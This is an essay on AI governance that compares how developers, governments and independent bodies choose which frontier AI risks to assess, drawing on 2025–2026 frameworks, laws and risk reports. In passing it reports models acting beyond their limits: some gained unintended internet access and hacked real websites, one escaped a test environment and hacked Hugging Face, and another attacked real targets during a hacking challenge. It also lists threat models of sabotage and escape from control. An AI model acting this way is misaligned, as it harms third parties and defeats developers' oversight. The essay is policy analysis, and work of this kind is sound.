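The innocent explanation for the rewording is that Anthropic could no longer answer the old question with its tests. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated by February. A commentary on the second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the best of the task-based tests had saturated by then too, which left the company less confident in its rating of "low". Anthropic had predicted after the February survey that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous". When tests no longer distinguish between individual models, it makes sense to look at how fast the whole series is improving. METR had recommended something close to this in the spring, when it asked for leading indicators such as trends in algorithmic efficiency.

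The reworded threshold also covers the gap that METR found in the February argument. A company can now meet the threshold through acceleration alone, without a model that replaces every researcher. This mattered because Anthropic met the speed condition while it still thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its research staff.

A more suspicious reader would note that Anthropic changed the question between one judgement and the next, since it listed the updated threshold among the changes made since its previous risk report. The version of the policy that applied to the August report took effect only a week before the end of the period the report covered. Replacing one junior researcher also sounds easier than replacing all researchers or doubling the pace of the whole company. If a developer can raise a threshold as its models approach it, it may never have to act on that threshold.

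The record so far fits the innocent explanation better. A company that wanted a threshold it would never reach would probably not have chosen one it met four months later, or let expectations count towards it. The saturated tests are also a real problem, which METR described independently. But Anthropic announced the result in a document for investors, where leaving out a known risk can bring legal trouble, and it had described the same indicators more reassuringly in its public risk report in August.

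Saturation explains why Anthropic needed a different question, but not why the threshold should be a factor of 2. METR's main estimate and its overall judgement would both have put the company over a threshold of 1.5 by October, but neither would have put it over a threshold of 3. METR's data gives no reason to prefer one of these numbers over the others, because the choice depends on how early people want the warning and how much delay they would accept from a false alarm.

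Anthropic could make future changes to its threshold's wording easier to trust by judging each new model under both the old and new wording for at least one report. Statistical agencies often do this when they change how they calculate a price index, so that users can separate a change in prices from a change in method. Readers could then see whether the new wording had changed the verdict, and the revision would matter little if it had not.

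## The case for and against developers setting the questions

Anthropic could reword its threshold for automated research without a regulator's permission, and other developers are similarly free to choose which harms they test for. Their main argument for keeping that freedom is that they have practical advantages outsiders would struggle to match.

### What developers know and how fast they can act

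A developer can test versions of a model that nobody else can use. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse a request, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. Developers also see how people misuse their models. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic writes that attackers' use of AI at every stage of an attack is a greater danger than AI developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) at scale, which it says many commentators focus on. In its view, using AI throughout lets attackers work faster and reach more targets with fewer resources. An outsider who had never seen such attacks might have tested only for exploits.

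Developers also see new models first. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and then required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. That summer it also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. A body that first saw Astra at release could not have influenced these decisions.

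But being first helps only if the developer looks for problems. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that models in one set of Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

Another advantage is that developers can change the questions quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times between late February and early July 2026. In 2024 it had stopped naming its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. The EPA took four years to replace the Yucca Mountain rule that the court struck down.

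But a company that can quickly tighten a rule can also quickly loosen it. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, any leading developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases. The objection is that a commitment is worth little if the company keeps it only while it still agrees.

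Some relevant information is too dangerous to publish. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic described certain weaknesses in its internal monitoring only in the unredacted version of its August report, to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. This is a good reason to let people with access to secret information help set the questions, but those people don't always work for a developer, since governments hold the secrets about nuclear weapons.

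Developers can also argue that they will pay if something goes wrong, which gives them a reason to look hard for danger. This argument holds for moderate harms, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic that killed millions. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one costs the owners nothing more.

Penalties can discourage developers from setting clear questions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the threat of fines gives developers a reason to write vaguely.

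### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI publishes the criteria it uses to choose harms, which it based partly on Meta's framework. It tracks a capability if the risk is:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
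4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once the event has happened.

A group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the threat model for each tracked category.

OpenAI has announced decisions that cover the three harms below but has not published a verdict on each criterion, so the entries are one reasonable reading.

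| Criterion | Novices make a known biological weapon | Someone builds a nuclear weapon | Someone swings an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, but materials are hard to get | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes, with harmless substitute tasks | Not fully, because key knowledge is classified | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | Yes | Unclear in deaths or dollars |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Doubtful | Arguable |
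| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| OpenAI's decision | Tracked | Research only | Outside the framework |

Nuclear weapons are at least as destructive as most of the risks OpenAI tracks, but they are not on its tracked list, largely because the company can't fully study them without classified information. It makes sense not to set a threshold that nobody at the company can test. OpenAI also still trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons, and it plans to consult US security officials. But a government laboratory with cleared scientists could run the tests, so the risk is missing from the list partly because OpenAI is the one making it.

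The election case depends more on values. OpenAI's definition of severity counts deaths, injuries and financial losses, and a manipulated election may cause none of these directly. Someone who considered losing fair elections a severe harm in itself would reach a different answer. The fourth criterion, that the risk be new, is also open to argument, because propaganda has a long history but until recently no program could hold a personal conversation with each of millions of voters.

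### Manipulation and cyberattack

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. The company removed it in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet the new criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists what the company would rely on instead, including restrictions on political campaigning with its products and investigations of influence operations. This is a serious argument, because testing a model before release reveals little about a campaign someone later runs through thousands of fake accounts. But OpenAI no longer sets a level of persuasive ability at which it promises to hold a model back.

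Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could be misused to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. It said the threshold built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people and how to test for this. The two companies had similar expertise but made opposite choices about roughly the same harm.

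Manipulation has since returned to one of OpenAI's lists. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, includes harmful manipulation alongside cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. But a law can put a harm on a developer's list without making the developer study it in any depth. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets out three levels of risk for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, and still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

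Cyberattack is the most surprising omission from Anthropic's core threat models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has no chapter, rating or threshold for people using the company's models to hack. Its policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic handles other harms through usage rules and separate research. Mowshowitz summarises the argument as cyberattacks not being catastrophic enough on their own, but still finds the omission odd.

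Much of the disagreement between the lists follows from how bad a harm has to be before it counts.

| Document | What counts as severe enough | Cyberattack | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Existential threats, destabilised global systems | Not listed | Not listed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tracked | Removed |
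| OpenAI's legal framework, 2026 | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident | Listed | Listed, without risk levels |

Anthropic held Claude Mythos 5 back from general release because tests showed a large improvement in offensive hacking. It instead gave access by invitation, through a programme to secure critical software. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes cyber as the biggest driver of change in the document. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had run one challenge 122 times on several models with internet access and the normal safeguards removed. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", largely because of these results.

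The same attack on the same website would affect a formal rating if a model chose to launch it, but not if a person told the model to. Anthropic may well respond sensibly in both cases. But because it has no published threshold for hacking by people, nobody outside the company can check whether it kept to its own rule.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

A developer may also decide that its model is acceptable because a competitor's model is already just as dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research centre GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks allowed this, explicitly or by implication. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

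OpenAI's clause is the clearest. It lets the company reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic has moved further towards this view. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not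 yet arisen.

Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a model past its research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also both approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that following its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower provision about security.

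These clauses make sense if attackers use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and all of them know about an unguarded model from one company. If a second company then removes its model's safeguards, the number who can get help stays at 100. But if only 40 know about the first model and another 30 know about the second, the number who can get help rises from 40 to 70, even though neither model has become more capable.

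Williams and colleagues make a related point about accidents. Harmful health advice, for example, probably increases with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. Someone might also combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

To use such a clause, a company also has to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well protected it is. Developers find capability hard to judge even in their own models, and they don't publish all their safeguards. A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards has a reason to relax its own safeguards, while the opposite mistakes leave them in place.

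Competitor clauses also allow risk creep, in which small increases in risk build up from one model to the next. If five developers in turn each raise total risk by 10%, the total rises by 61% (1.1^5). OpenAI's promise to stay more cautious than the other developer would stop it from becoming the least cautious company, but other developers could follow the same rule and all end up only slightly more cautious than the worst one.

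Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison is fair, but aviation regulators hold every company to the same rules, and Anthropic's reason for its competitor clause is that AI lacks such rules. Anthropic says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough. The lack of common rules is a reason to accept competitor clauses for now, but also a reason for someone other than a developer to set the common standard.

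### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and a reason for each score. The criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

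Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would have scored 54%, which means many of the missing commitments were ones a competitor had already made.

The twelve companies' median score for identifying risks was 16%, and the best available practice scored 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had yet thought of. They worked from a fixed list, typically weapons and cyberattack, and had no defined process for noticing omissions. All twelve also scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

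Events in 2026 showed why a fixed list can be a problem. Anthropic's threat model for misaligned AI covers systems that do harm on purpose, but not sloppy work or honest mistakes. It lists eight routes to disaster, including sabotaging safety research and escaping from the company's control. Mowshowitz argues that most of the damage surrounding a recent incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, was incidental to what the models were trying to do. Showing that the eight listed routes are blocked is weak evidence that an unlisted one is blocked too, because Anthropic designed its defences around those eight.

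The scores have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure what a company has written down, which may differ from what it does, and whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. Scoring also takes judgment. The team based its criteria on a risk management framework whose development one of its members, Siméon Campos, had led, so SaferAI was also setting the questions. A young field will naturally do badly in a comparison with aviation. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which now requires each risk report to explain how the company chose its threat models.

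The gaps also matter outside the companies, because lawmakers have copied from these documents. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators may therefore be more likely to miss a harm that developers leave out.

### What happens when drug companies set the question

A low score doesn't show that developers choose questions that suit them. The best evidence on that kind of bias comes from medicine, where researchers have compared hundreds of studies with different sponsors.

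Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly. Drug companies sponsored 33 of the 42 reports they found, and about 90% of the sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's own drug. The paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, describes the result. Companies sponsoring trials of better drugs cannot alone explain this pattern, because those trials would have agreed on a ranking instead of forming a circle.

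The team found possible sources of bias in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the results. For example, a company can give the rival drug at a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects. Every measurement in such a trial may be accurate, because the bias comes from the comparison, as it did when researchers compared fields of GM maize with fields sprayed with atrazine.

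The 90% figure comes from one competitive area of medicine, and the average effect is smaller. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks for bias, and they were better at concealing who had received which treatment. Someone who checked only how well a company carried out its study would probably miss the problem.

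*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviews 36 studies of an earlier step in research, the choice of which topics to study at all. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour work on things they can sell. Seven used internal company documents, which revealed strategies for steering whole fields towards topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions. This is the closest parallel to a developer choosing which harms to track.

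AI developers' lists of harms could reflect a similar bias. Most of the harms they track involve an attacker or a malfunctioning system, which a company can address with filters and monitoring while ordinary customers use the product as before. Harms that grow with ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, would be more expensive to reduce, and they mostly fall outside the developers' frameworks. But developers could arrive at much the same lists without any bias if they included only the most severe harms, since a pandemic is far worse than any of the harms from ordinary use. The lists alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

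### Findings against a developer's own interest

Developers found their own models dangerous several times in 2026, although the medical evidence would suggest that such findings are rare. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level and that the rating required stronger safeguards. The threshold, tests and conclusion were all OpenAI's own, and the result was expensive for the company.

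Anthropic even corrected a rating it had already published, which The Next Web said is rare in safety reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rated its models' answers used the models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people held some 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. When Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of worrying misuse. It still concluded that its February rating of "very low" for known biological and chemical weapons had been too favourable.

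These disclosures are good evidence that both companies sometimes answer their own questions honestly. They are weaker evidence about how the companies choose the questions, since OpenAI could report on Astra's hacking only because hacking was on its list. An alarming result can also be good publicity for an AI company, because announcing that a model can break into well-defended systems shows customers and investors how capable it is. A drug company gets no similar benefit from reporting a side effect.

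Medical researchers could measure sponsorship bias because many studies of the same kinds of product had no company sponsor. Frontier AI has very few assessments in which outsiders both chose the questions and had enough access to answer them, so nobody can yet say whether a similar bias exists or how large it is.

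## The case for and against governments setting the questions

A government can order a company to hand over a model, which gives it access that other outsiders lack. Voters can also remove a government whose view of acceptable risk they reject, but they can't remove a company's board. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have adopted rules on frontier AI risk that name harms developers must assess but leave most other choices to the developers.

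### Who may decide how much risk is too much

A company that releases a model accepts some risk on behalf of people who had no say in it. Deciding how much risk is acceptable means judging, for example, how much to value a human life or future generations. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies already make these judgments implicitly when they release models. They call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to make the judgments openly, by setting risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, unlike the capability thresholds that developers use now. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing a worrying estimate.

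Other industries already have numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

But governments set very different limits on risk. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly risk ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs and benefits. So a regulator with the right to choose a limit may not have thought hard about it. People can at least look up the limit and campaign to change it.

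Koessler and colleagues recommend against using risk thresholds to decide releases yet, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They suggest using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

How much a model may help attackers under a government's risk limit depends on estimates of the existing risk. In a hypothetical case, a government decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000. If 20 groups a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model, the existing risk is about 2 in 10,000. The model could then make each group 1.5 times as likely to succeed before it reached the limit. If only two groups a year try, the existing risk is about 2 in 100,000, and the model could make each group six times as likely to succeed.

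Developers know more than governments about what their models can do, but they have little idea how many groups are attempting attacks. Governments know more about this from their intelligence agencies. Koessler and colleagues give this split as one reason risk estimates are poor. It is also a good reason for governments to supply at least the assumptions about attackers.

### What the EU requires

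The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most advanced models. A voluntary code, which independent experts drafted, sets out one way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
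- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on examples that include discrimination, public mental health, the environment and concentration of power. SaferAI found that most company frameworks rely on a fixed list of risks, a weakness this requirement addresses. But a developer can still consider a harm such as emotional dependence on chatbots and then drop it, for example because it doesn't think the harm is specific to the most capable models.

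The developer makes most of the remaining choices. It writes the scenarios, picks the tests and defines the tiers of risk. It may go ahead only if it determines that the risk is acceptable, and it must justify that decision to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. The Code sets no limit on the probability or number of deaths.

The Code is more exact about people who might steal a model. Developers must protect against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code has no equivalent description of the people who might misuse a model to make a weapon, although one would be useful.

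### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, is more exact about the size of the harm. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

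- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

On a plain reading, the second item doesn't cover cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help, and neither does Anthropic's August risk report. The law also leaves out manipulation.

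SB 53 settles part of the dispute over baselines. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model the law covers. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives it too. The rule covers only published information, so it doesn't help with the harder case of a model that works out why a particular experiment failed.

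New York's law is nearly the same as California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final signature to 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main addition is a state office that can issue regulations. Developers pay for the office through fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

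| Choice | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by three routes |
| Attacker and route | Developer decides, except for a minimum attacker in cases of theft | Developer decides |
| Tasks | Developer decides, within rules on quality and outside testing | Developer decides |
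| Baseline | Mostly left to the developer | Excludes information available without foundation models |
| Threshold and period | Developer sets the tiers; no fixed period | Law sets the size of the harm, developer sets the capability; no fixed period |
| Burden of proof | Developer must justify that the risk is acceptable | Developer must publish and follow its own framework |
| Systems | Models with systemic risk, including during development | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including internal use |

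These rules do almost the reverse of what the argument from legitimacy suggests. If regulators have the best claim to decide anything, it is how much risk the public should bear, yet none of the rules states an acceptable probability of harm. Governments can reasonably avoid a strict limit because the risk estimates are poor, but they could still publish a provisional one and ask each developer to explain how its capability thresholds relate to it.

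### How much force the rules have

The EU's rules have been enforceable only since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million under the 3% limit, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

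The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, including extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

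In the United States, the states and the federal government disagree about who should regulate AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York enacted the law soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. The order, issued in December 2025, can't repeal state AI laws, but it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court.

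### Governments as testers

Governments can also choose questions by testing models themselves. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon created a body with the same name inside its national standards agency. Neither had legal power to demand access to models, so both depended on agreements with developers.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. By 2026 the institute was running the hacking challenge in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets.

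The US body changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks but also had to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. The next month, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. The White House has since reached an agreement on outside evaluators.

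CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

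The first result is useful to anyone choosing a model, because CAISI asked the same thing of both countries' systems. For the second, CAISI also compared the systems, but it counted only the Chinese government's narratives. A user in India or Brazil might want to know about the American government's too. CAISI may have measured what it intended to, but its list of topics reflected the US government's concerns.

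### Staff and access

Critics doubt that governments have the people to do this work. The unit responsible for using the EU's powers over frontier models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The problem extends beyond Europe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

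A team of 36 can do more than its size suggests. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. If 36 people each worked 45 weeks a year and did nothing else, they could complete nearly 60 studies of that size. They could not run many laboratory trials as long and expensive as Active Site's, but a government can have someone else run the trial, and writing the question takes far fewer people. A government can also recruit experts if it pays for them, as Britain's institute has done by hiring more than 100 technical staff.

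Access may be a bigger problem than staff. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, the EU learned about it from a company blog post. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained about this. The break-in happened shortly before the AI Office's new powers began, so the next incident will be a fairer test of its access.

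California receives less information. SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of internal models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition involves death, injury or a catastrophe. If nobody was hurt, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only if a model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. California could therefore miss early warnings that would help it improve its questions.

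### Slow rules and fast models

Governments are also slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about eighteen months before it takes effect. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until two years later. The EU has since postponed other parts, including rules for certain high-risk systems, to December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

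International standards, which governments often rely on for technical detail, are slower still. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, by comparison, revised its policy four times in just over four months.

This is a strong argument against writing test tasks into law, because a benchmark can become useless within a year. It is a much weaker argument against letting governments choose which harms to assess or how much risk is acceptable, because the number of deaths that people consider catastrophic doesn't change when a new model comes out. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that risk thresholds can outlast particular safety measures, since a company can change its methods as long as it stays below the threshold.

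The choice of which systems to cover falls in between. California's cut-off of 10^26 operations is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing. The legislature anticipated this and wrote in the bill that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might later pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

The EU Code deals with the delay by requiring developers to review their own frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. This avoids waiting for legislators, but it gives developers more control over the questions.

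### Capture by industry or by the party in power

A regulator is captured when it serves the interests of those it is supposed to oversee. New York's law gives critics some reason to suspect capture. As Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes, the original bill prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to changes, and the final law instead follows California's approach of publishing and reporting.

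Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That criticism was fair because the bill didn't define "unreasonable risk", but legislators could have added a definition. Instead, they adopted California's text and gave up the part of the bill that would have let the state, rather than the developer, decide when a model was too dangerous to release.

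California had narrowed its own plans in a similar way. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law also requires developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", which lets the industry help define good practice. This doesn't prove capture, since a legislator could sincerely believe that governments should gather information before imposing limits.

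The EU Code is evidence that governments don't simply copy developers' lists of risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and three months later the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI can no longer leave the subject out, though it could still study it only lightly.

A separate danger is that the party in power will shape the questions to suit itself, and the two testing institutes are more exposed to this than the laws are. A minister can change an institute's priorities with an announcement, while changing SB 53 takes a vote in the legislature. The arrangements that let a government update its questions quickly also let a new administration drop questions it dislikes.

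The record from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Both countries kept their tests for weapons and hacking through the changes, probably because politicians of most parties worry about these risks. Britain dropped bias as a topic, and the United States added Chinese propaganda. An institute could protect itself somewhat by publishing why it chose each topic and which topics it rejected. Voters could then see when a change of government, rather than new evidence, had changed the list.

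### The state's own uses

Governments also use frontier AI, and their rules cover few of the dangers of those uses. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal agency lawfully used a model in an operation that killed more than 50 people, the developer would not have to treat that danger as catastrophic under SB 53.

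These exclusions have a legal basis. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries, and a US state has little power over the federal government. The European exemption also has limits. A company that sells the same model to the public and to an army must still assess the public model, and the Code's examples of wider risks include concentration of power, which could cover a government's use of AI against its own citizens.

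Some broader assessments also leave out military uses. Qiao and colleagues' report for the World Internet Conference, published in November 2026, says that military uses of frontier AI bring safety and security risks and are an important part of AI safety governance, but it doesn't examine them because they fall outside its research focus. Its contributors included Chinese technology companies, universities and research groups from several countries. A report on such a wide subject has to leave some topics out, and these groups would have found it hard to agree on military AI.

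Defenders of government control can reply that armed forces rightly assess their own systems in secret, because publishing the weaknesses would help an enemy. But secrecy doesn't require the armed forces to set their own questions. A parliamentary committee or an inspector with security clearance could choose which harms to examine and keep the results confidential. Without such a check, a defence ministry that assesses its own AI has the same conflict of interest as a developer that tests its own model, and outsiders are even less likely to find out what it left out.

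## The case for and against independent evaluators and mixed panels

A developer wants to sell its model, and a government may want to use it. An outside body with neither interest could ask questions that both would rather avoid. Several such bodies already work on frontier AI. People call nearly all of them "independent", but they do different jobs and have very different amounts of control over the questions.

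### Three roles for outsiders

An outsider can check a developer's answer, choose its own question, or set questions jointly with other groups. For Anthropic's August risk report, a checker would ask whether the evidence supports the "low" rating for misaligned AI. An evaluator with its own question could ask how much Claude helps people who want to hack, which has no chapter in that report. A mixed panel could have decided, before anyone started writing, whether the report should cover hacking.

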